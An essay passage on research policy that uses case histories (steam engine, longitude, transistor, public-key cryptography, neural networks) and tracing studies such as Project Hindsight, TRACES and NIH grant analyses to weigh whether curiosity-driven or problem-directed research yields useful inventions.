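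Cocks's evening is strong evidence for the value of number theory, because someone who knew the subject found in hours what people who didn't know it had missed for years. But number theory wasn't strictly necessary. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, thought of a way to agree on a key using only ordinary encryption. One person sends many puzzles, each hiding a different key. The other solves one at random and replies with its label, which doesn't reveal to an eavesdropper which puzzle was solved. With a million puzzles that each take a million steps, the two people do about a million steps of work each, and the eavesdropper has to do about 500 billion on average. Merkle's method gives far less protection for the effort than RSA does, but it shows that people could have made a start without Euler's work.

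The case also counts against the premise that people working on a problem can't specify the tool they are missing. Diffie specified this one quite precisely, and other people found it within two years. Mathematicians had supplied the ingredients long before, with no use in mind, but it took people with a practical problem to see how to use them. Those people also needed computers, and in the opening of their 1976 paper, reproduced in Living Internet's *Public Key Cryptography (PKC) History*, Diffie and Hellman give cheap digital hardware as a reason better codes had become both possible and necessary.

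### The steam engine

Around 1700, English mine owners had to lift out more water the deeper they dug. They had pumps but not enough power to drive them, and horses were expensive.

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, had a steam engine working by 1712. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a spray of cold water condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. The weight of the atmosphere also explains why Dewey's household pump fails at 33 feet. Natural philosophers had studied it since the 1640s, partly because pump makers had run into that limit. In 1690 the French physicist Denis Papin described a small cylinder in which condensing steam drew down a piston. Historians don't know how much of this work Newcomen knew about. He may have relied on science that was partly a response to a practical failure, or he may have worked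 out most of the engine by trial and error.

The engine wasted a lot of coal. In the 1760s James Watt, an instrument maker, was repairing a model of it for the University of Glasgow when he realised that each stroke used much of its steam to reheat the cylinder, which the spray had cooled. He condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. In one popular version of the story, he got the idea from the chemist Joseph Black's discovery of latent heat, the large amount of heat that steam gives up as it condenses. Watt denied this, but said that Black's knowledge and way of reasoning had helped him.

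The general theory came last. Inference's *Agents in the Ether*, a review of Hunt's work, notes that the science of thermodynamics developed only after steam engines had become widespread. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked whether there was a limit to the work that any engine could get from a given amount of heat. He imagined a perfect engine that could run equally well in reverse, and argued that no other engine working between the same two temperatures could beat it. Otherwise one could use the better engine to drive the perfect one backwards and get work from nothing. In the form that later physicists gave the result, the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work is

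1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C (373 degrees above absolute zero) and a condenser at 30°C (303 degrees), the limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. Watt's engines managed a few per cent.

Newcomen and Watt show that people can sometimes build a revolutionary device without a theory of it, as the F-1 engineers did on a smaller scale. But Carnot asked one of the most general questions in physics because he cared a great deal about engines, which puts him with Pasteur in Stokes's terms. He is therefore a poor example for keeping scientists away from fundamental questions.

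His theory did eventually help engineers. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to design an engine as close as possible to Carnot's ideal. He found the ideal cycle impractical and had to compromise, but his engine was far more efficient than the steam engines of the time. This help came nearly two centuries too late for the mine owners of 1700.

### Longitude at sea

Sailors in the eighteenth century could find their latitude from the height of the Sun or a star, but they had no reliable way to find their longitude, or east-west position. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000, a fortune at the time, for a method accurate to half a degree on a voyage to the West Indies.

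The answer was known in principle. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a navigator can work out how far east or west he has come by comparing local time with the time at home. To keep the error within half a degree, or two minutes of time, on a six-week voyage, a clock had to gain or lose less than three seconds a day on average, despite the ship's rolling and large changes of temperature. Isaac Newton told Parliament that nobody had yet made such a watch.

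Astronomers hoped to use the sky as the clock. The Moon moves against the stars by about its own width every hour, so a navigator could measure the angle between the Moon and a star and look up the Greenwich time at which that angle would occur. The combined error of the measurement and the tables had to stay within about one sixtieth of a degree, because an error of that size shifts the longitude by nearly half a degree. In 1714 sailors had neither an instrument that precise nor accurate tables of the Moon.

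John Harrison, a Lincolnshire carpenter who had taught himself to make clocks, finished his first sea clock in 1735. He built a second and then spent 19 years on a third, for which he invented a strip of two metals that corrected for temperature. None of the three was accurate enough to win the longitude prize. While working on the third, he noticed how well a small watch with a fast, heavy balance could keep time, and he used the idea in his fourth timekeeper, which was about 13 centimetres across. On a trial voyage to Barbados in 1764, its error was about 39 seconds, or less than ten nautical miles, and the limit for the full prize was thirty.

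Harrison's career resembles the maze with dead ends near the exit. His large clocks kept improving, but further improvement probably would not have been enough. He succeeded by switching to a different kind of machine while still working on the same problem.

The lunar method matured at almost the same time. John Hadley's octant, which he showed to the Royal Society in 1731, made the angle measurable at sea. Tobias Mayer, a German astronomer and mapmaker, used Euler's mathematics to produce tables of the Moon that were accurate enough. On the Barbados voyage, lunar observations gave the longitude to within about thirty miles. Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, then published the *Nautical Almanac*, starting with the edition for 1767. It cut the calculation from several hours to perhaps half an hour.

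The Board of Longitude had been giving Harrison money since 1737, but in 1765 it paid him only half the prize and kept asking for more proof. He had reason to complain, but the board's long support complicates the story in Dava Sobel's bestseller *Longitude* (1995), which made the dispute famous as a contest between a lone genius and the astronomers who tried to cheat him. Navigators also kept using the lunar method after Harrison built his watch. A copy cost hundreds of pounds, so most ships went without one for decades, and navigators who had one used the Moon to check it.

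Critics of detached inquiry are right that nearly everyone in this story had longitude in mind. Charles II had founded the Greenwich observatory in 1675 for that purpose. The lunar tables are a partial exception, because they rested on Newton's theory of gravity, and in the 1740s mathematicians such as Euler studied the Moon partly to find out whether Newton's law was exactly true. So one of the two solutions drew on fundamental science, but the one that succeeded first used hardly any. Parliament therefore did well to offer its prize for any method that worked.

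### The transistor

After the Second World War, AT&T wanted something better than the vacuum tube, which was bulky, used a lot of power and burned out. William Shockley, a physicist at its research arm, Bell Labs, had a design for an amplifier with a metal plate close to a thin layer of semiconductor, a material such as silicon or germanium that conducts electricity only moderately well. A voltage on the plate should draw electrons into the layer and let more current through, so a small signal could control a larger one.

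He had good tools. Physicists had applied quantum mechanics to solids in the late 1920s and the 1930s, and wartime radar work had given the industry very pure germanium and silicon. But when his group tried the design in 1945, the effect was more than a thousand times smaller than the theory predicted.

In 1946 another member of the group, John Bardeen, proposed that electrons could get stuck at the surface of the semiconductor and shield the interior from the plate. The group largely stopped trying to build an amplifier and studied surfaces instead. In November 1947 Bardeen's colleague Walter Brattain found that he could overcome the shielding by putting a liquid that conducts electricity between the plate and the semiconductor. A month later he and Bardeen pressed two closely spaced gold contacts onto a piece of germanium and got an amplifier.

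This case comes as close as any of the six to a researcher stepping back from a problem and returning with the solution, and it took less than two years. But the group stepped back only a little. The failure of their own device led them to a foundational question about the material they were already using, and their employer still wanted an amplifier. Von Braun's proposal for the F-1 was of the same kind.

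They also found something slightly different from what they had been looking for. One of the contacts in the working device injected charge into the germanium, so the device didn't operate as Shockley had planned. His original idea wasn't made to work until about 1960, when others at Bell Labs used a thin layer of oxide to stabilize the surface of silicon. Almost all computer chips now use transistors of that type.

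The group needed quantum mechanics to understand the surfaces it was studying, but by 1945 quantum mechanics was already available. The group still lacked knowledge about the surfaces themselves, and the people who found it had a practical use in mind.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections, and it learns by adjusting the strength of those connections. The pressing problems were tasks that people do easily but can't reduce to rules, such as reading handwriting or translating a sentence. In the 1980s most researchers wrote rules for such tasks anyway, or used statistical methods that needed an expert to choose what to measure.

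The idea of the neural network came from the study of minds. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a simplified model of nerve cells to show how a brain could carry out logic. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built on their model with a machine that learned to classify simple patterns. The US Navy funded his work, hoping it would have practical uses.

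Researchers needed a better way to train networks with several layers. *Backpropagation* works backwards from an error in the output and calculates how much each connection contributed to it, so that the program can adjust them all. Several people found versions of this method independently. Engineers in the 1960s used related mathematics to plan flight paths, and in 1970 a Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, published the general method in a study of rounding errors. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular with a 1986 paper. Rumelhart was a psychologist who wanted to explain how people think.

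Networks that recognise images also have mixed origins. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the brains of cats and found some that responded to edges at a particular angle in one small part of the visual field. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for the Japanese broadcaster NHK, copied this arrangement in a network. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs combined a similar design with backpropagation in 1989 and trained it on about 7,300 handwritten digits, mostly from envelopes that passed through the Buffalo post office. The trained network misread about 5% of new digits.

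The *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, owes less to the brain. Around 2014, translation networks compressed each sentence into a single fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and they did badly on long sentences. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this bottleneck with a method they called *attention*. For each word of the translation, the network takes a weighted average of its descriptions of all the words in the original, giving most weight to those most relevant to that word. In 2017 a group at Google built a network almost entirely from attention and tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French. Because it could process all the words of a training sentence at once, it made better use of the available chips.

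In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the next best entry. Their network was similar in kind to LeCun's but much larger. They trained it on over a million labelled pictures, using two graphics cards that engineers had designed for video games.

The missing pieces came from people with different goals. Some wanted to understand the brain, some wanted machines to read envelopes or translate sentences, and the chip designers wanted to sell gaming hardware. Curiosity about minds may have mattered most in the periods between successes. In the 1970s, and again in the 1990s, most computer scientists thought neural networks were unlikely to be useful in practice, and a researcher who cared only about the next benchmark would have had good reason to leave the field.

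### What six chosen cases can establish

| Case | Pressing problem | Tools at hand | What was missing | Did its makers have a use in view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Messages to and from ships | Wired telegraphs, induction | Waves that travel far; an aerial and receiver for them | Hertz no, Maxwell partly (cables), Marconi yes |
| Public-key cryptography | Secrets and signatures among strangers | Shared-key codes, couriers, early computers | The idea of a public key; a calculation that is hard to reverse | Yes for the idea, no for most of the number theory |
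| Steam engine | Flooded mines | Pumps, horses, some knowledge of air pressure | A way to turn heat into motion | Yes; Carnot's theory came later and also had a use in view |
| Longitude | Ships lost at sea | Good land clocks, star charts | A clock that works at sea; accurate lunar tables | Yes for the clock, mostly for the tables |
| Transistor | Unreliable vacuum tubes | Quantum theory, pure germanium | Knowledge of semiconductor surfaces | Yes |
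| Neural networks | Tasks that people cannot reduce to rules | Hand-written rules, statistics | A trainable network, large data sets, fast chips | Mixed, and some makers had an unrelated use |

As with Google, the answers in the last column depend on how far back one goes. If a historian credits each invention to whoever added the last piece that made it work, all six came from people with a use in mind: Marconi, the inventors of RSA, Newcomen, Harrison and Mayer, the Bell Labs group, and the translators at Google. If she goes back to the earliest idea each invention relied on, she can find somebody curious behind almost every one: Faraday, Euler, the philosophers who weighed the air, Newton, the founders of quantum mechanics, or McCulloch and Pitts.

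Even so, the cases rule out some sweeping claims. Useful tools don't come only from people who need them, as Hertz shows, or only from detached inquiry, as Newcomen and Harrison show. The premise that nobody working on a problem can specify the missing tool holds for Preece, who never asked for radio waves, but it fails for Diffie and for the Parliament of 1714, which asked for a way to find longitude to within half a degree.

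Many of the pieces came from people who had a different use in mind, so they fit neither of the usual descriptions. Cable engineers helped shape the theory behind radio, radar engineers purified the germanium, and games companies paid for the chips. A society could therefore get some of the benefits claimed for detached inquiry by having many people work on different practical problems, provided they publish what they find.

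None of the six cases fits the strong form of the advice claim, in which someone drops a pressing problem, takes up an unrelated question out of curiosity, and returns with the missing tool. The Bell Labs group came closest, but its members never moved far from work on the amplifier. Rutherford left wireless telegraphy for more fundamental physics and went on to discover the atomic nucleus. This was an excellent decision for physics, but it didn't help solve the problem of ships in fog.

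Six famous successes also cannot give a success rate, because they leave out the failures. The budget claim needs a count that starts with the research, or with a large set of inventions not chosen for their fame, and uses the same rule throughout for how far back to look.

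## Studies that trace inventions back to the research behind them

In the 1960s and 1970s, several American researchers and government agencies tried to make such a count by *retrospective tracing*. They chose a set of successful inventions and listed the pieces of research that each one depended on. They then classified each piece by what the researchers were trying to do, and calculated what share had no practical aim.

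The results of these studies depend heavily on decisions that investigators make before they start counting, such as how far back to look. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an invention of 1960 depended on 40 pieces of research done since 1945, of which 4 had no use in view, and on 60 earlier pieces, of which 50 had none. Investigators who count only the research since 1945 will correctly find that 10% of it had no use in view, while those who count all 100 pieces will correctly find 54%.

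### Twenty weapons

The US Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and wanted to know how much that research had contributed to its weapons. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering published the results in *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report on a study directed by an army colonel, Raymond Isenson. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other military equipment, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo, a howitzer and a transport aircraft. They tried to cover the main types of weapon, and did not favour those that seemed likely to contain a lot of new science.

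Each team looked for things in the new weapon that its predecessor lacked. They asked the engineers where an idea had come from, then asked whoever the engineers named, and went on until they reached the person who had thought of it. They counted *events*, where an event is somebody having a new idea and showing that it can work. With about three months for each weapon, the teams documented 710 events, which Isenson thought was between a third and a half of what a more thorough search would have found.

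| What the researchers were working on | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Technology for a system already in engineering development | 20% |
| Technology for a planned or experimental system | 41% |
| Military technology of general use, such as propellants | 27% |
| Technology with no military aim | 3% |
| Science with a practical problem in view | 9% |
| Science with none | 0.2% |

The top two rows add up to the study's best-known figure, the 61% of events that were aimed at a requirement of a specific system. The bottom row represents one or two events out of 710. In more than 85% of the technological events, people with an application in mind had defined the problem before the researchers solved it.

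These numbers appear to be strong evidence against the premise that nobody can specify a missing tool from within a problem. But Isenson also found that in about 85% of cases someone brought the researchers a basic problem and they came up with a new solution, while in fewer than 5% someone asked them to make an existing solution work. So the weapon designers could usually say what they wanted a part to do, but not what sort of part would do it. Diffie was in the same position when he described public-key cryptography before anyone could build it.

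The researchers were also less tied to one problem than one might conclude from the 61%. About two-thirds of the events happened before anyone had begun to design the weapon in which the teams found them, and Isenson believed that more than 80% had at least three uses outside the 20 systems. One of the richest sources of events was Navaho, a long-range missile that never entered service. Its engineers had goals that existing technology could not meet, and they were free to try several approaches at once. The teams traced guidance systems, airborne digital computers and liquid-fuel rocket engines in later weapons back to Navaho.

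The scientific events show a similar pattern. Many of the weapons relied on research on information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and the transistor. Isenson found that most of this research was not tied to any particular weapon, but that the people guiding it knew the design engineers' problems in detail. This is good evidence for what Stokes called use-inspired basic research, and it suggests that scientists can be very useful to engineers without working on the engineers' current problem.

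### What happened before 1945

The teams generally looked no further back than 1945, though they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. This excluded most of the science that defenders of detached inquiry like to cite, such as quantum mechanics and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves. It also undercounted recent undirected science. By Hindsight's own estimate, such science could take 20 years or more to get into the design of a weapon, compared with a median of nine years for problem-oriented science, so a search going back about 20 years would find very little of it.

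Isenson, who ran the study, wrote that nobody could draw a valid conclusion from Hindsight about the long-term value of undirected research, which he thought had been "of immense value" over 50 years or more. He added that if the teams had counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law in the 20 systems, the total would have far exceeded the number of recent events. The preface also warns that the study did not examine the role of basic science. People who quote the 0.2% as a measure of the value of curiosity-driven research are therefore claiming more than Isenson did.

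Some of this care may have been a response to criticism. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in *Science* in 1966 that early results had worried the National Science Foundation and the White House science office. The first draft of one section concluded that recent undirected science had contributed very little to the weapons. After the two offices complained, the Defense Department changed it to say that recent science had contributed most when it was oriented towards a need. The new wording is more favorable to science but doesn't contradict the original.

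Hindsight's count also leaves out science's indirect help to engineers. Isenson thought undirected research had contributed more by training people and producing instruments than by supplying ideas for weapons. He found that the 23 universities with the most military research funding awarded about a quarter of the country's doctorates in the physical sciences and engineering, but had trained about half of the contributors who held doctorates. He recognised that these universities may have attracted better students. Still, if research is a good way to train engineers, Hindsight's count of ideas misses one of its main benefits.

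### Five civilian inventions

The National Science Foundation published a study in 1968 called *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, usually known as TRACES. For it, researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute traced the origins of five innovations back as far as the 1850s. The five were the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ceramics called ferrites, and matrix isolation, a technique in which chemists trap unstable molecules in a frozen gas to study them.

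About 70% of the events they found were *non-mission* research, which sought knowledge with no particular application in mind. About 20% were research for a practical purpose, and the remaining 10% were development. Non-mission events were most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and about 90% of them happened at least ten years before it. Research with a practical purpose was most common in the final decade before the innovation.

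This timing explains much of the difference between TRACES and Hindsight. The Navy received its first Mark 46 torpedoes, one of Hindsight's 20 systems, in 1963. If the torpedo had followed the same pattern as the five civilian innovations, its non-mission research would have peaked between 1933 and 1943, before Hindsight's usual starting date. TRACES would also have looked very different with that starting date. It would have missed the electron microscope, because it was already on sale by 1940.

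A later study for the US Army shows how an investigator might reasonably choose the shorter period. Lyons, Chait and Long (2006), in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, identified 134 events behind a tank, a helicopter and two missiles. They write that they could have traced the tank's infrared sights back through solid-state physics to the beginnings of quantum theory and found events all along the way. They counted only improvements on the previous weapon because the Army wanted advice on managing its laboratories. Most of their events then came late in development, but they warned readers not to conclude that basic research was unimportant.

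An Army manager can't do much about quantum theory, so this was a sensible choice for that purpose. The budget claim requires looking further back, but there is no obvious place to stop, and credit becomes hard to assign. The chemistry of the 1850s contributed to the contraceptive pill and also to dyes, explosives, fertilisers and thousands of other products. Counting a piece of that chemistry as one event behind the pill gives it too much credit for the pill and far too little for everything else.

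### Classifying, choosing and weighing

The two studies also defined research with no use in view differently. TRACES classified events by what the researchers were trying to achieve. Hindsight called work "undirected" only if it was not clearly part of a larger programme coordinated by an agency with a practical mission. In practice, this mostly meant small university projects by one or two people. Hindsight classed all eight events in the history of the transistor as directed because they took place at Bell Labs, which was interested in applications. Even research done there purely out of curiosity would have counted as directed.

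Hindsight's definition depends largely on the institution's motive, while TRACES's depends on the scientist's. The second is closer to what people usually mean by curiosity but harder to apply, because scientists don't always mention their practical hopes in their papers. Someone reading Maxwell's theory of light a century later could easily overlook his work on electrical standards for the cable industry. TRACES may therefore have counted some research as non-mission when the scientist did have a practical use in mind, and Hindsight almost certainly made the opposite error.

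The choice of inventions also affected the results. Two of the five in TRACES, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are mainly tools for scientists, which helps explain why they owed a great deal to science. Hindsight included a howitzer that had more range than its predecessor and was light enough for a helicopter to carry. Its development took only five to seven events, including better steel and a way of welding aluminium.

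Each sponsor got an answer that suited it. The National Science Foundation exists largely to pay for basic research, and TRACES found that basic research was behind most of what it traced. The Defense Department wanted to know whether it could save money by relying on research paid for by others. Isenson found that it had directly or indirectly funded 94% of the work its weapons used, although by his estimate it funded only 55% to 65% of the country's research, and he concluded that it couldn't rely on others to do the job. The 94% is unsurprising, because the department that wanted the weapons was likely to fund the research for them. This doesn't mean that either group cheated, since a military department will naturally study weapons, but neither sponsor had much reason to choose rules that would have favoured the other.

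Both studies also gave every event equal weight. Isenson defended this by asking what use a transistor would be in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors around it were still large and leaky. He reasoned that since the computer needs all its parts, every event that went into it had essentially the same value.

This argument is flawed because a contribution can be necessary but easy to replace. If one engineer had not thought of a smaller capacitor, another probably would have fairly soon, whereas some discoveries might have taken decades longer without the people who made them. Isenson himself accepted that weighting events equally makes sense only within a single weapon, and that an event with many uses must be worth more than an event with one.

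The weights given to events can greatly change the result. The eight transistor events are about 1% of Hindsight's 710. If each counted as 50 ordinary events, the transistor's share would rise to 400 out of 1,102, or 36%. Nobody knows the right weight. In Hindsight, a larger one would favour directed science, because the study classified the transistor that way. In TRACES, it could favour either side.

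### Medical advances

The most influential tracing study in medicine was *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), by the physiologist Julius Comroe and the anaesthetist Robert Dripps. They complained that people argued about research policy with anecdotes, and set out to provide data instead. They asked doctors to vote for the most important recent advances in treating diseases of the heart, blood vessels and lungs. The resulting list of ten included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and the prevention of polio. With the help of about 140 advisers, they then picked 529 key articles that had made these advances possible.

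Comroe and Dripps found that 41% of the key articles were not clinically oriented and that 62% reported basic research. They called an article clinically oriented if its author mentioned even a passing interest in a disease, and basic if the author tried to find the mechanism behind an effect, whatever the motive, so an article could be both. Stokes asked nearly the same two questions in his book 20 years later.

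About 37% of the key articles reported basic research with no clinical aim, so they count as detached inquiry. Another 25% reported basic research that did have a clinical aim, like Pasteur's work on rabies. The combined 62% is a good argument for asking how the body works, but only the 37% supports doing so without patients in mind.

In 1987 Richard Smith objected in the *British Medical Journal* that the choice of the study's key articles rested on the judgement of Comroe, Dripps and their advisers, and that they had not explained their methods well enough for others to check the selection. This is a serious problem, because thousands of articles might have been relevant and only 529 were chosen. Two scientists who already believed in basic research could have produced a list that favoured it without meaning to mislead.

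In a study published in 2003, Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason tried to repeat the work and concluded that the original was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They also tried a method that left less to personal judgement. They began with important advances in newborn intensive care, followed the references in the relevant papers back through several generations of earlier papers, and classified those papers by type of journal. By this method, only 2% to 21% of the research behind the advances was basic.

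The new figures have weaknesses too. The care of newborn babies may depend less on basic science than heart surgery does. A study of mechanisms will count as clinical if it appeared in a clinical journal. Following references is also likely to miss the oldest and most general science, because doctors who write about ventilators for premature babies do not cite Boyle's law. Grant, Green and Mason made a strong case against relying on the 62%, but their figures are not better estimates of the same thing. The gap between 62% and 2% has at least as much to do with differences in method as with differences in the medicine studied.

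Hindsight did better on repeatability. Two teams separately studied the Mark 46 torpedo, and one looked at almost 40% more events than the other. The longer list contained about 90% of the events on the shorter one, and the teams got essentially the same results for who paid for the research, who did it and what it cost. This shows that different people can get similar answers if they follow the same rules, but not that the rules were right, since both teams used the same starting date and the same definition of an event.

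Tracing studies can more safely support the claim that some basic research contributes to useful inventions. *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, an article on how to judge the benefits of animal experiments under European law, describes a more recent study of two drugs. The cancer drug ipilimumab depended mainly on 433 publications over 46 years, and the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor on 355 over 47 years. Many of these publications reported basic research, and it is very unlikely that none of it mattered. But a funder can't tell from a list of 433 publications which ones were unnecessary for developing the drug.

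### The missing failures and the missing alternatives

All these studies suffer from survivorship bias, which affects the evidence for both applied and basic research. Hindsight left out engineers who spent ten years on a guidance system that nobody adopted, and TRACES left out chemists whose curiosity led to nothing useful.

Isenson acknowledged that he had no control group and had not investigated failures. He rightly argued that failures are very hard to define, since even an abandoned missile like Navaho contained a lot of useful technology, and disproving one hypothesis can be as important as proving another. But he also assumed that ways of managing research that appeared less often in his data were less effective, when they might only have been less common.

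The 0.2% is undirected science's share of the events, not its success rate. If undirected science had received 0.1% of the military's research money, it would have produced twice as many events per dollar as the average. If it had received 10%, it would have produced only a fiftieth as many as the average. Isenson says that the department sponsored relatively little undirected research, as he defines it, but gives no figure from which to calculate this.

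Isenson does provide some numbers that come closer to a rate. Research received about a quarter of the department's combined budget for research and exploratory development, yet science accounted for only 9% of the events. Isenson took this as a sign that much of what the department called research was really technology. It could also mean that science produces fewer usable results per dollar within 20 years, as the long delays would suggest.

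At the universities, research centres with a practical mission, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, received less than a quarter of the research money. But 75% of the universities' events came either from these centres or from mission-oriented programmes elsewhere on campus. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because those other programmes had their own funding. Even so, this is probably the best evidence in Hindsight that research with a practical purpose was more productive in the short run, and it is more informative than the 0.2% figure.

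By Isenson's very rough estimate, the events behind the 20 systems cost about $600 million, or 6% of the $10 billion, so the study's count left out most of the money. Some of the other 94% went into different weapons, some into research that became useful only later, and some was presumably wasted. The study doesn't show how much went to each, so it can't be used to judge whether the department should have spent more or less on research.

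Tracing also can't show what would have happened otherwise. An investigator who traced radio would give Hertz full credit for discovering radio waves, even though his rival Lodge might have found them soon after. The engineers in Hindsight would get full credit too, though some must have had rivals a few months behind them. Even when a discovery was irreplaceable, the money might have been better spent on other research. Finding out would require comparing funded research with similar unfunded research and following both forward.

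## Evidence from patents, grants and wartime research

Economists can now make such comparisons, at least in part, because computers can link millions of grants, papers and patents. They can start with every grant an agency awarded, including those that led nowhere. They can also look for cases where an accident or a war gave some scientists more money, more freedom or a tighter deadline than others. Much of this research concerns American medicine, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest single funder of the life sciences and scientists acknowledge its grants in their papers.

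### Steps from a paper to a patent

In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University looked for chains of citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles, to measure how many steps separate each patent from science. As the economist Clancy explains, a patent that cites a research article directly is at distance 1. A patent that cites no article but cites a distance-1 patent is at distance 2, and so on.

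Papers also have a distance, which is the number of citation links between a paper and a patent. Suppose a chemist publishes a theory of how certain molecules fold, a second chemist cites it in a paper on enzymes, and a detergent company cites the enzyme paper in a patent. The enzyme paper is at distance 1 and the theory paper is at distance 2.

Eighty percent of papers with at least one citation led to a patent through a chain of citations, and 61% of patents led back to a paper. Most of these chains were two to four steps long. Papers on nanotechnology and computer hardware averaged around two steps, while papers in mathematics averaged about five, presumably because mathematics usually reaches inventors through another science.

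Long citation chains are easy to find, so the 80% figure is weaker support for Flexner's view than it appears. If ten later papers cite each paper, three steps of citations lead to as many as 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 papers. Even if patents cited only 1% of all papers, picked at random, the chance that they cited none of those 1,110 would be about 1 in 70,000. Nearly every paper would therefore have a chain to some patent, whether or not its ideas influenced the invention. The figure also doesn't separate research by motive, so a paper from Bell Labs counts the same as one by Hertz.

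Short citation chains are probably better evidence than long ones. Clancy describes work by Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer, who found that patents closer to science tend to be more valuable. This may be because science makes inventions better, but companies may also search the scientific literature more carefully when they expect an invention to make money.

### Following grants forward

Li et al. (2017) avoided the problem of long chains by counting only patents that cite a paper directly. They examined 365,380 grants, almost all of those NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 8% led to a patent by the funded scientists or their institutions, 31% produced a paper that a private company's patent cited, and 5% produced a paper cited in a patent on a drug that reached the market.

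These figures are roughly the kind of success rate that Vannevar Bush never gave, and they avoid the survivorship bias of Hindsight and TRACES. But a citation is a weak sign of usefulness. Li et al. point out that applicants cite papers for legal reasons and may cite too many. The count can also understate a grant's usefulness, because it misses the scientists the grant trained and the papers that influenced a patent only through other papers.

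Li et al. then asked whether basic or applied grants did better. There is no agreed way to tell the two apart, so they tried several measures. They used a computer program to record whether each grant's summary mentioned a disease, whether the research involved human subjects or patients, and which organisms it used. They also checked agency records to see whether NIH had asked for proposals on the topic or the scientist had suggested it.

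Patents cited the results of 35% of the grants that mentioned a disease and 30% of those that did not. Research on patients did no better than other research. Topics that NIH had requested did about as well as topics that scientists chose, though the requested topics led to slightly more marketed drugs. Even work on simple organisms with no mention of disease was almost as likely to lead to a patent as work on higher animals. Grants that did not involve patients kept gaining links to drug patents after the others had levelled off, so basic research might have looked even better over a longer period.

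This result doesn't fit well with either Sarewitz's view or Flexner's. The undirected grants should have done much worse if science drifts when nobody steers it, as Sarewitz argues, and much better if thinking about use is harmful, as Flexner argues. Li et al. suggest that the distinction between basic and applied research may not help much in deciding what to fund.

But the groups may look alike only because the program misclassified some grants. Suppose that patents cite 40% of applied grants and 25% of basic ones, and that a third of the grants in each group belong in the other. The apparent figure for applied grants would be two-thirds of 40% plus a third of 25%, which is 35%. For basic grants it would be two-thirds of 25% plus a third of 40%, which is 30%. These match the observed figures, but the true gap would be 15 percentage points, not 5. Nobody knows how many grants the program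 got wrong, but a geneticist who studies worms has good reason to mention cancer when she applies to a health agency for money, and the program could then count her basic research as applied.

All the grants also came from an agency whose job is to improve health. Its reviewers may have turned down the biology least relevant to medicine, and biologists with no interest in medicine may have applied elsewhere. The comparison is therefore better evidence about foundational questions in a field with a practical purpose than about inquiry without one.

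### A lottery inside the funding rules

A grant that leads to a patent might have gone to a subject where companies were about to make discoveries anyway. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) addresses this problem by using an oddity in how NIH chooses which grants to fund.

Committees of specialists in a scientific topic, such as cell signalling, score and rank the applications, but the money comes from institutes that each cover a disease or a part of the body, such as the National Cancer Institute. Each institute funds its applications in order of their rank within their own committees until it runs out of money. The same committee might give equal ranks to two applications on cell signalling, one about cancer and the other about diabetes. If the cancer institute's money lasts a little further down its list that year, only the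 cancer application gets a grant.

The economists compared research areas whose grant applications looked equally good but which had received different amounts of funding because of where the cut-offs fell. They checked that these differences looked random and that applicants could not have predicted them. An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.3 more patents by private companies (2.7 in the version published in 2019), or about one for every two or three grants. They counted all private patents in the affected areas, including those that cited no NIH research, so the figure allows for companies that cut their own research when the government paid for something similar.

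About half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, much as Bush had expected. An official who looked only for cancer drugs from cancer research would miss about half of the benefit. But research with a practical aim can also help with other diseases, since someone who studies cell signalling to cure cancer may help people with diabetes. The finding is good evidence that people can't predict where research will be useful, but it is little help in deciding whether scientists should stop trying to be useful.

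This is the most convincing evidence so far that public research causes inventions, because the money arrived more or less by chance. The value of the patents is less certain. Companies patent many things that never help a patient, and Azoulay and colleagues could give only a range of estimates for the patents' private value. Their method also depends on grants close to the cut-off, so it can't show what would happen if NIH doubled or halved its budget. They also didn't set out to compare basic grants with applied ones.

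### Scientists who have time to fail

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to pay for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a method for altering a chosen gene in mammalian cells. They thought the new DNA would almost never reach the matching sequence in the cell's own DNA. Capecchi took the money and spent nearly all his effort on the third project. Four years later he had good evidence that it would work, and the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for this work.

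Capecchi said that if he had failed, his funding would have ended and few people would now know his name. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell his story in *Incentives and Creativity* and ask whether it is typical. They compared scientists supported by the NIH with those supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organisation that tries to make it safer for scientists to take on such risky projects.

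| | NIH project grant | Howard Hughes appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three to five years | Five years, usually renewed at least once |
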